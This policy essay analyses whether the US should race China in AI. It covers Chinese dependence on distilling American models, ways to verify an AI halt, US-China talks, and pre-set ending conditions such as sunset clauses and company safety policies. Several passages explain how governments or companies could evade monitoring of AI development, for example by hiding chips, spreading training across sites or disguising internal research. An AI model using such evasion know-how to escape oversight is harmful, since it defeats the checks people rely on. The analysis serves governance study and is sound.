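David Sacks has argued that every month counts because America is only six to nine months ahead. He assumes that China would keep its present speed if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, object that the relevant gap is the one that would exist after a slowdown. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips, stolen secrets and answers from American models used to train Chinese ones.

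Some experts compare Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to share this view. He banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap.

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. First, the government could limit the computing power that American companies may use, or their use of AI to do AI research. This would shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it. At IFP's rate, giving up half of one's computing power would shorten it by a little over three months. Second, companies could keep developing but hold new models back for longer to test them. If they waited six extra months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months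 of new models to learn from, and the gap may stay the same or widen. ChinaTalk notes that such a delay isn't really pacing, because capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before.

If the US halted completely, Chinese developers could use existing American models to draw close within months. To overtake those models, they would have to rely on their own work, which is about 13 months behind on IFP's figures. Overtaking might therefore take about a year if Chinese computing power kept growing at its present rate. China's dependence on American models makes a slowdown or temporary halt much safer than Sacks implies, but that dependence wouldn't protect the US if American development stopped for good while China's continued.

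In the test, dependence lowers the rival's chance of winning if one's own side stops. If that chance were 0.20 instead of 0.30, racing would cut it by only 10 percentage points, and the case for racing would fail. Dependence strengthens the case for a slower programme even more, and such a programme was already better than racing in the base case.

Chinese companies differ in how much they depend on American models. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that some laboratories distil American models to make up for a shortage of data, so it is misleading to generalise about the whole country. If the strongest laboratory relied least on American models, a national average would overstate how much an American slowdown would hold China back.

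American companies are also trying to end the dependence. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences held, the American lead might grow towards 13 months, but an American slowdown would no longer slow China, so each month of waiting would shorten the lead by a full month. A six-month halt would then leave about seven months, roughly today's lead. A cautious leader has some room to slow down whether or not it ends the dependence, but it can't fully have both the larger lead and a dependent follower.

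Cutting China off could also strengthen it eventually, by forcing its laboratories to do more original work. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned that China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to originality.

Automated research could end the dependence sooner. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese company MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped to train itself. ChinaTalk finds that China has relied most on copying American models, and is closest to matching them, in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software on its own. Since most AI research is software work, Chinese laboratories would need this ability to improve their models without American ones to copy. An official relying on China's dependence should watch how Chinese models perform on research engineering after access to American models is cut.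 If they keep improving at the old rate, an American slowdown will shrink the American lead more than ChinaTalk expects.

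## Verified restraint as a reason to stop

A rival that could catch up might agree not to try. Whether that ends the case for racing depends largely on whether anyone can verify that the rival is keeping the agreement. The United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned them but provided for no routine inspections. Soviet scientists then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and Western governments learned its scale mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989. The United States came to little harm, because it could still deter a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons. A country that stopped developing AI because of a similar promise might have no such fallback.

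### What checking adds to a promise

In the illustrative figures used so far, racing passes the lesser-evil test only if it cuts the rival's chance of winning by more than 18.75 percentage points. A rival stronger than the one in the base case might have a 0.50 chance of winning if it carries on after one stops, 0.10 if one races, and 0.02 if both stop. If it promises to stop and one gives it a 30 percent chance of keeping its word, its chance of winning if one stops is about 0.36 (0.3 × 0.02 plus 0.7 × 0.50). Racing would cut that to 0.10, a drop of about 26 points, so the promise doesn't end the case for racing.

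Adding inspectors who would catch cheating nine times in ten, early enough that one could resume racing and hold the rival's chance to 0.15, lowers the rival's overall chance to about 0.14. Racing would then cut it by only about 4 percentage points. Even a rival certain to cheat would have a chance of only about 0.19, so the case for racing fails however little one trusts the rival.

The promise alone would also have been enough reason to stop for anyone who thought the rival had more than about a 44 percent chance of keeping it. But nobody can measure a government's honesty that precisely, and people who favor racing will always rate it lower than people who don't. The two sides could, however, settle a dispute about how often inspectors catch cheats by running trials.

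A verified halt removes the case for racing only while verification continues, because the rival keeps its chips and engineers and could start again. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. A similar expulsion of AI inspectors would revive the case for racing, though it would also serve as a warning that the rival might be resuming work.

### What inspectors could check

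*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually work, but warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

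Chips are the easiest thing to count because a handful of companies make nearly all of the best ones and keep sales records. Those records miss chips that smugglers resell. They also miss Chinese-made chips, so an agreement would need access to Chinese factories too.

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Nvidia developed location software on this principle in 2025. The method misses chips that never connect to the server, and it doesn't show what a chip is computing. The chip's owner must also trust the method. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in one of its chips, so Chinese engineers would want to take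 any monitoring device apart before accepting it.

Power use is hard to hide at large scale. A recent AI chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment. A thousand chips need only 1.4 megawatts, which could easily be a factory's power use. A power reading also doesn't distinguish training a model from serving customers.

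Inspectors could look for large training runs by monitoring the cables between groups of chips, since the first stage of training needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use, and a developer can spread this work over many sites. A rule about large training runs might therefore miss much of what American companies now do.

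Records of chip use could fill part of this gap. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training, and that the developer hand over a record of how the training went. Inspectors would then rerun a few randomly chosen segments and compare the results. If 5 percent of the segments were false, checking 60 would expose at least one false segment about 95 percent of the time. The scheme would not detect training on chips it doesn't cover. Developers would also have to let inspectors rerun their most valuable work, perhaps at a sealed site that both countries control.

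Inspectors can count chips in person, but only at sites they are allowed to enter. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings at the same site. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors the right to visit places the host has not declared, a right that governments and companies both dislike.

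Staff can report violations that instruments miss. If each of 1,000 people on a secret project had a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, exposure that year would be almost certain. With 20 people, the chance would be about 18 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently. In a country that punishes informers harshly, each person's chance of exposing the project could be far below 1 percent. Informers can also be wrong, as American intelligence found with the Iraqi defector Curveball.

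The methods are more useful in combination, because a violator has to hide its chips, electricity and staff at the same time. Four methods that each caught 40 percent of violations would together catch about 87 percent, provided they failed for unrelated reasons.

### Algorithms and automated research

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer under a fixed limit on computing power could train a model that would have needed eight times as much at the start. An agreement would have to lower its limit regularly to hold capabilities at the same level.

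Improving an algorithm may take only a few people and a few hundred chips, and the result fits on a memory stick. The best clues are likely to come from staff, or from what researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American work on fission had stopped appearing in journals and warned Stalin that the Americans were building a bomb. Chinese laboratories publish a lot, so a sudden stop would be a clue, but a government that knew this could have them keep publishing minor results.

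The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a long international halt, proposed a draft agreement in 2025 that would restrict some research as well as computing power. It would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, an advanced chip from 2022. Few governments would accept such intrusive rules, but their strictness gives a fair idea of how much a looser agreement would leave unchecked.

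Checks on chips would still catch some work on algorithms, because an algorithm does little harm until somebody runs it at scale. But a rival could save up improvements during a halt and then use them all at once.

Using AI to do AI research is even harder to detect. A data centre running thousands of coding agents for a bank looks much like one running them to design the next model. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to read samples of the agents' work, including customers' secrets. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor would be hard to verify for the same reason. A limit on the computing power a company may use internally would be easier to check, provided the company could not disguise its own researchers as customers.

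### Catching a violation in time

Inspectors don't need to catch every violation. The American negotiator Paul Nitze defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by arguing that verification was good enough if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies a similar idea to nuclear material. It aims to detect the loss of eight kilograms of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, because turning it into a bomb takes much longer.

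For AI, one would compare how long it takes to detect a secret programme with how long the programme needs to win. Suppose that both countries halt when the rival is seven months behind, and that the rival needs a one-year lead to win. The rival cheats, and inspectors have a 15 percent chance each month of finding out. The leader needs two months to restart, so it must discover the cheating at least two months before the rival gains that lead.

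| Speed of the secret programme | Months to draw level | Chance of doing so before the leader restarts | Months to lead by a year | Chance of doing so before the leader restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the normal rate | 14 | 14% | 38 | 0.3% |
| Normal rate | 7 | 44% | 19 | 6% |
| Twice the normal rate | 3.5 | 78% | 9.5 | 30% |

A secret programme would probably be slow, because it could use only the chips it managed to hide. It would also have no new American models to learn from, which would delay it by several months, according to the estimates given earlier. In the top row, a rival that cheated would have a fair chance of drawing level but almost no chance of winning.

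The bottom row describes a rival whose AI systems do much of their own research. Inspectors good enough for the slow programme would miss nearly a third of fast ones. So an agreement is much easier to police if it is reached before research is largely automated, although a leader with the same technology might also recover faster. The 15 percent is a guess, and a better estimate will require experience with actual inspections.

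### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first talks as part of trade negotiations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on September 24.

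Both governments published a record of Xi's visit to Washington that week. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", a further exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The AI passage in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same commitments but calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list uses "AI".

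Neither record commits anyone to slow down or to admit an inspector. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American record doesn't define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". But a Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an important pathway for AI governance and wanted the United Nations to play the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

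In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo says that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but neither side would learn from it how fast the other is going. It could even slightly strengthen the case for racing by making a race less dangerous. In University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du present this narrow scope as an advantage, arguing that Washington can cooperate on containing incidents without trusting China or slowing down. They are probably right that this is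 easier to agree on, but it leaves the lesser-evil argument largely unchanged. National reporting rules would, however, create records that inspectors could later use.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI.

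The most specific commitment came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said this had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) found that neither side had explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

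The talk of joint guardrails is even less solid. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. VOA reports that in Shenzhen Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

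| Subject | Where it is recorded | Way of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | both governments' September records | meetings either happen or don't |
| Incident channel | both governments' September records | none announced |
| AI under human control | Chinese account of Xi's remarks in November | none announced |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview | none announced |
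| "Minimum guardrails" | press report | none announced |
| Limits on developing AI | neither September record | none announced |

By the standard of the earlier example, these agreements should hardly change anyone's estimate of China's chance of winning. VOA reports that Chris McGuire said on a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He added that China is still near enough to think it can catch up, which complicates any talks. A halt would freeze China in second place. Washington could offer more chips in return, but they would help China catch up faster if it cheated.

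### Whether a racer has a duty to ask

People who justify racing by saying that China won't stop are relying on a testable claim. The duty Moellendorf describes, to pursue diplomatic remedies during a war, seems at least as strong in a race, because the people a race endangers cannot make diplomatic offers themselves.

Asking also has little downside compared with what it might gain. In the base case, racing beats stopping by only 0.5. If a checked halt cut the rival's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.05, it would avert an expected harm of 10 and add no danger from racing. A government that saw only a one-in-ten chance of Beijing agreeing would still expect to gain about 1 from asking, twice what it gains from racing. It could also keep racing while it asked, just as the United States kept deploying missiles in Europe in the 1980s while negotiating to remove them.

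A rival can drag out talks, inspectors can steal secrets, and a government might slow down too early because it hopes for a deal. These risks are reasons to set deadlines and limit what inspectors see. They would justify refusing to seek a deal only if they outweighed the chance of success.

Refusing to ask Beijing whether it would stop doesn't make it any more willing to do so. If China would have turned down every reasonable offer, racing might still have been permissible, and the government that never asked was lucky. If China would have accepted one, a safer course was available and the justification had failed. The government couldn't then plead an honest mistake, because it had chosen not to find out. The Model Penal Code similarly denies the "choice of evils" defence to people who were reckless or negligent in judging that their conduct was necessary, if the charge requires only recklessness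 or negligence.

An insincere offer would not satisfy the duty. In 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and many critics thought he had designed the proposal so that Moscow would refuse it. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted its terms in 1987. The Americans had also asked for the right to inspect almost any site at short notice, but retreated when they realized Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States.

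American AI companies would face that problem too, since they have been slow to give even invited evaluators all the access they promised. As a modest test, each country could open one large data centre to the other's inspectors for a few months. If China refused, that would be some evidence for racing, but weak evidence if the offer would have frozen China's position without giving it anything in return. Neither government's September record mentions such an offer, and the public can't count a private one as support for racing.

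## Writing the ending conditions down in advance

Even if China admitted inspectors, somebody would still have to decide that the case for racing was over, and that person would probably be running the programme. Such people can be hard to convince. General Groves, for example, wanted near certainty before he would rule out a German bomb. Someone in his position can keep delaying the decision without being dishonest, because the evidence arrives piece by piece and there is nearly always a sensible reason to wait for more.

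Writing the conditions down early helps because people choose them before they know which answer they will want. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders argues that people should ask which rules anyone in a similar situation should adopt, rather than make each dangerous decision on their best judgement at the time. These include rules that help them tell whether racing is the best path or "a hubristic self-delusion".

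There are three main devices for setting ending conditions in advance. A sunset clause ends an authority on a set date unless somebody renews it. A tripwire is a condition that obliges a government or company to stop once it is met. An outside reviewer checks whether the justification still holds and may have the power to end the programme. If nobody does anything, a sunset clause stops the programme, while a tripwire lets it run until someone reports that the condition has been met. Governments have used all three to limit emergency and war powers, so there is a long record of how they perform.

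### The case for sunset clauses

In *The Ethics of Emergency*, a chapter of his book *The Lesser Evil* (2004), Michael Ignatieff argues that a democracy may suspend some liberties after a terrorist attack if this really makes people safer, but that it should suspend as few as possible and set time limits. Roosevelt and Churchill had near-dictatorial powers in the Second World War, which their countries quickly dismantled when it ended. Ignatieff worries that a war on terror, fought against one group or rogue state after another, has no such end. A race to stay ahead of every possible rival has no such end either.

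Ignatieff's example is Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act, which Parliament passed in 1974 after bombings in Birmingham and had to renew periodically. The Terrorism Act that replaced it in 2000 has no renewal requirement, and he calls this its chief danger. But Parliament kept the first act going, in successive versions, for a quarter of a century. The renewal requirement had some value because it made ministers repeatedly defend the law in public, but it didn't end the law.

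### Emergencies that presidents renew every year

In 1973 a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. The oldest was Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which also made any new emergency lapse after a year unless the president renewed it.

Presidents simply renewed national emergencies. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number now active at 48. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979 in response to the hostage crisis in Iran, and every president since has renewed it.

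The total makes the Act look worse than it is. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list updated to June 2026, allows a fairer count. Presidents declared 33 emergencies from 1979 to September 14, 2001, when George W. Bush declared one over the terrorist attacks. Presidents later revoked 22 of these, including those on Nicaragua in 1990 and South Africa in 1991, though they folded several others into newer emergencies. Nine were still in force in 2026. One, from 1980, seems never to have been ended or renewed.

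Only one of the 33 expired under the sunset clause. It protected Russian property connected with uranium from dismantled weapons, and it ran out in June 2013. By then Barack Obama had declared a new emergency that protected the same property. Another emergency, on Iran, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because its renewal came late, but it is still in force. Most of the early emergencies did end, but almost always because a president chose to end them.

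Six of the 33 had the same title, "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". The statute behind American export controls had an expiry date, and when Congress let it lapse, presidents declared an emergency and used that temporary power to keep the controls in force. The controls may well have deserved to continue, but a sunset clause does little if the people it binds can get the same authority elsewhere.

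Congress was supposed to be a further check. Under the 1976 Act, the two houses could vote to end an emergency without the president's consent, until a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that kind of vote invalid. In 2019 majorities in both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

Courts have been better outside reviewers, but not consistently. Harry Truman seized the steel industry in April 1952, citing the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in June. Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) applies that line to Trump. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Turkey faced an emergency in its Kurdish region, but ruled that this did not justify holding suspects for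 two weeks or more without bringing them before a judge.

Yaser Hamdi's case went more slowly. The government held Hamdi, an American citizen, in a navy prison as an enemy combatant, without access to a lawyer. A federal appeals court declined to intervene because it considered the executive best placed to make military judgements. The Supreme Court did not rule that he could contest his detention until June 2004, more than two years after his capture. AI evaluators will face the same temptation to defer, since a company can say that only its own staff understand its models, and a government can say that its evidence about China is secret.

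### An authorisation that outgrew its enemy

On September 18, 2001, President Bush signed the Authorization for Use of Military Force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and anyone who had harboured them. It had no sunset clause. The required link to the attacks was meant to limit its use, much as a tripwire would, but the officials who used the power also decided whether the link existed.

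The government's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* for 2019 lists the groups then covered by the 2001 authorization for military force as al-Qaida, the Taliban, some of their affiliates in Afghanistan, al-Qaida's branches in Yemen, North Africa and Syria, al-Shabaab in Somalia, and ISIS. The United States used force that year against all of them except the North African branch. Human Rights First's *ISIS, Shabaab, and Al Qaeda in India* points out that none of al-Qaida's official branches existed on September 11. ISIS had been an open enemy of al-Qaida since 2014.

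Officials at the highest level decided each addition after studying intelligence on the group's links to al-Qaida or the Taliban, and they put some of the details in a classified annex. Each decision may have been defensible. ISIS was a serious threat, and Congress might well have granted new authority to fight it if a president had asked. But no president needed that vote, because the old authority was still in force.

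At a House hearing in 2023, Michael McCaul, then chair of the foreign affairs committee, defended the operations as necessary and said they had prevented many attacks. In the same statement, he noted that Congress had not revisited the authorisations in over two decades and that 90 percent of House members had not been there when it passed them.

On Christmas Day 2025, American forces struck two ISIS sites in Nigeria under the 2001 authorisation for the use of military force, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Nine days earlier, members of both parties had introduced a bill to repeal that authorisation, according to *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars* (2025), from Rep. Jayapal's office. The bill would end the authority 240 days after becoming law. Legilist's *Sunset for the 2001 Authorization for Use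 of Military Force Act* (2025) shows that the bill went to committee.

In December 2025, Congress did repeal the separate 2002 authorisation for war with Iraq, 22 years after American troops overthrew Saddam Hussein. Trump had cited the authorisation in January 2020 to justify a strike that killed an Iranian general.

Repeal also has limits, because a president can act under other powers. The White House report attributes the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, on the Houthis in Yemen and on alleged drug traffickers at sea to the president's constitutional powers, with no vote by Congress. An AI company that promised to limit only pretraining could similarly turn to reinforcement learning, which the promise wouldn't cover.

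### What OpenAI promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The condition addressed a weakness in the argument for racing. Someone who races only to keep AGI from being built carelessly has no reason to continue once a careful developer is about to build it. But almost every term in the condition was open to dispute. OpenAI would have had to judge that a competitor was close to building AGI, that it was careful, and that its goals were good. By 2026 an outsider could have argued that Anthropic met the description, and OpenAI could have denied it on any of the three points. The promise was also no help with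 China, since few Americans would have called a Chinese project value-aligned.

OpenAI later used the promise to reassure people. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way. Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" about it and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. That is a coherent reason to drop a promise to help one project win, but dropping it also removed the only published condition under which OpenAI would have left the race.

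The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a condition that works in the other direction: OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

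OpenAI's clause follows the logic of the lesser-evil test, because one's own precautions prevent less harm once a rival has made the world more dangerous. The requirement to announce the change is good because it gives outsiders something to dispute. But OpenAI judges both the rival's system and its own, and if two companies adopted the same clause, each could cite the other's release as a reason to weaken its safeguards. The rule about keeping stronger safeguards than the rival would slow this decline but couldn't stop it, since a company could comply by staying slightly above a falling standard. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause publicly, so nobody knows how well it would work in practice.

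### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, was much closer to a true tripwire. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures, though Anthropic itself judged whether that had happened.

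The commitment lasted about 29 months, until version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective February 24, removed it. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic would reportedly no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them.

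The argument about other developers is the familiar one about a less careful rival, and it may be right. But Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when OpenAI and Google were already its competitors. If having competitors is reason enough to abandon a promise to pause, the promise meant little when Anthropic made it. The company could answer that it had expected governments and other developers to follow its example, and that they mostly hadn't. A company whose promise depends on that expectation should include it in the promise, for example by committing to pause for a year and to extend the pause only if others pause too.

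TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic's old policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. He also complains that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, and that it now relies on arguments that it considers reasonable.

The changelog in the July 2026 text supports part of that complaint. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were probably improvements, and a policy on a new technology should change as people learn. But a condition can't bind a company for long if the company can rewrite it every month or two, so a written condition doesn't guarantee a pause. It isn't necessary for one either, since Anthropic paused some of its work in 2026 because of its own security and training problems,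 after it had dropped the promise to pause.

### A waiting period

Amodei's proposal of November 2026 takes the decision away from the company. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants a law requiring a developer whose new model is much more capable than the last to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A government agency could extend the wait. Developers could hardly deny that a model had improved, though they could dispute whether the improvement was large enough to trigger the wait.

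The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the older model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. During a 75-day wait, researchers do work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so they lose 25 days. If the new model would make research five times as fast, they lose 60. The rule therefore delays research most when AI is doing most of it, which is also when people most need time to study the AI and when the pressure to waive the rule would be greatest.

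Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. For two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. If the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the rule delays the company by only about five days, so keeping to it won't show much about how well the longer wait would hold up under competition.

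Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that no outsider can check the rule and that Anthropic decides for itself where safety work ends and capabilities work begins. It says outsiders can't check the company's six-week delay in pretraining either, because none of them saw the original date. But it accepts that the delay was real, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law thus provided some of the assurance that an outside reviewer would, and a legal duty to publish training dates in advance would provide more.

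| Condition | What triggers it | Who decides | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018: stop competing and assist | a careful project is close to AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI dropped it in 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025: loosen safeguards | a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | apparently unused |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023: pause training | scaling outruns safety procedures | Anthropic | Anthropic removed it in February 2026 |
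| Amodei's proposed law, 2026: wait 60 to 90 days | a new model is much more capable | a government agency | not yet law |
| Anthropic's trial, 2026: wait 14 days | a new model advances the frontier | Anthropic | too recent to judge |

In every case where a condition has been in force, the company it bound also decided whether it had been met. Outside reviewers are now looking at some of the evidence. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is useful information that the company could have kept private, but METR can't order anyone to slow down.

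Another problem is that a company that pays its reviewer can choose a lenient one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed that evaluators have no financial ties to developers, and that a system of ratings and assignments keep companies from shopping for lenient ones.

### Whether a rival could exploit published conditions

The main objection to publishing conditions is that a rival can read and exploit them. China could hide its progress to trigger an American stop, or wait for an American deadline to pass. Barack Obama faced a similar objection in December 2009, when he sent 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan and announced that they would begin coming home in July 2011. Critics said he had told the Taliban how long to wait.

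A good objection to a fixed stopping date is that a rival can count on the authority ending then. The objection is weak against a sunset clause, because the authority can be renewed if the danger remains.

A stall is harder to fake if the ending condition depends on facts that are expensive to stage. In the earlier example, only 20 percent of active programmes showed a cancelled training run, and finding one was more than enough to end the case for racing. If the rival learned to stage cancellations, the finding would still be enough as long as fewer than about two-thirds of active programmes could produce it. A rival that really cancels its largest run to fool the Americans has also slowed down. Statements by officials should never be triggers, because officials can make them without giving anything up.

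A rival might also sabotage an American company to trigger a safety tripwire. But if foreign agents can make a developer's systems break their limits, the developer has lost control of those systems and ought to stop for that reason.

Secrecy also has a drawback, since Beijing has no reason to meet a condition it has never heard of. One compromise is to publish which kinds of fact matter and who judges them, but leave the exact thresholds with the reviewer in a sealed document. The developer then couldn't change the thresholds unnoticed, and Beijing couldn't aim just below them.

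The record of emergency powers also suggests that the people most likely to manipulate an ending condition are those it restrains. American presidents renewed old emergencies without any foreign enemy persuading them to. A company that wants to keep racing can overstate China's progress more easily than China can understate it, because the company's own government is inclined to listen to the company.

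Ignatieff takes a more basic objection from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who thought a state must be able to suspend its own rules. By his reasoning, even Odysseus, tied to the mast, would have to untie himself and fight if pirates boarded his ship. A developer that has promised to wait 90 days might likewise discover that China is about to overtake it. Ignatieff answers that rules should be hard but not impossible to change, and he notes that Schmitt went on to defend Hitler's dictatorship.

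Ending conditions written in advance can include an override, as long as the people bound by them can't use it alone. It could require the reviewer's consent and a public statement of the reason, and lapse after a few weeks. In South Africa, the constitution lets parliament extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, for up to three months, but every later extension needs 60 percent of the members. Under a rule like that, an emergency that only its managers still believed in would eventually end because too few members would vote to extend it.
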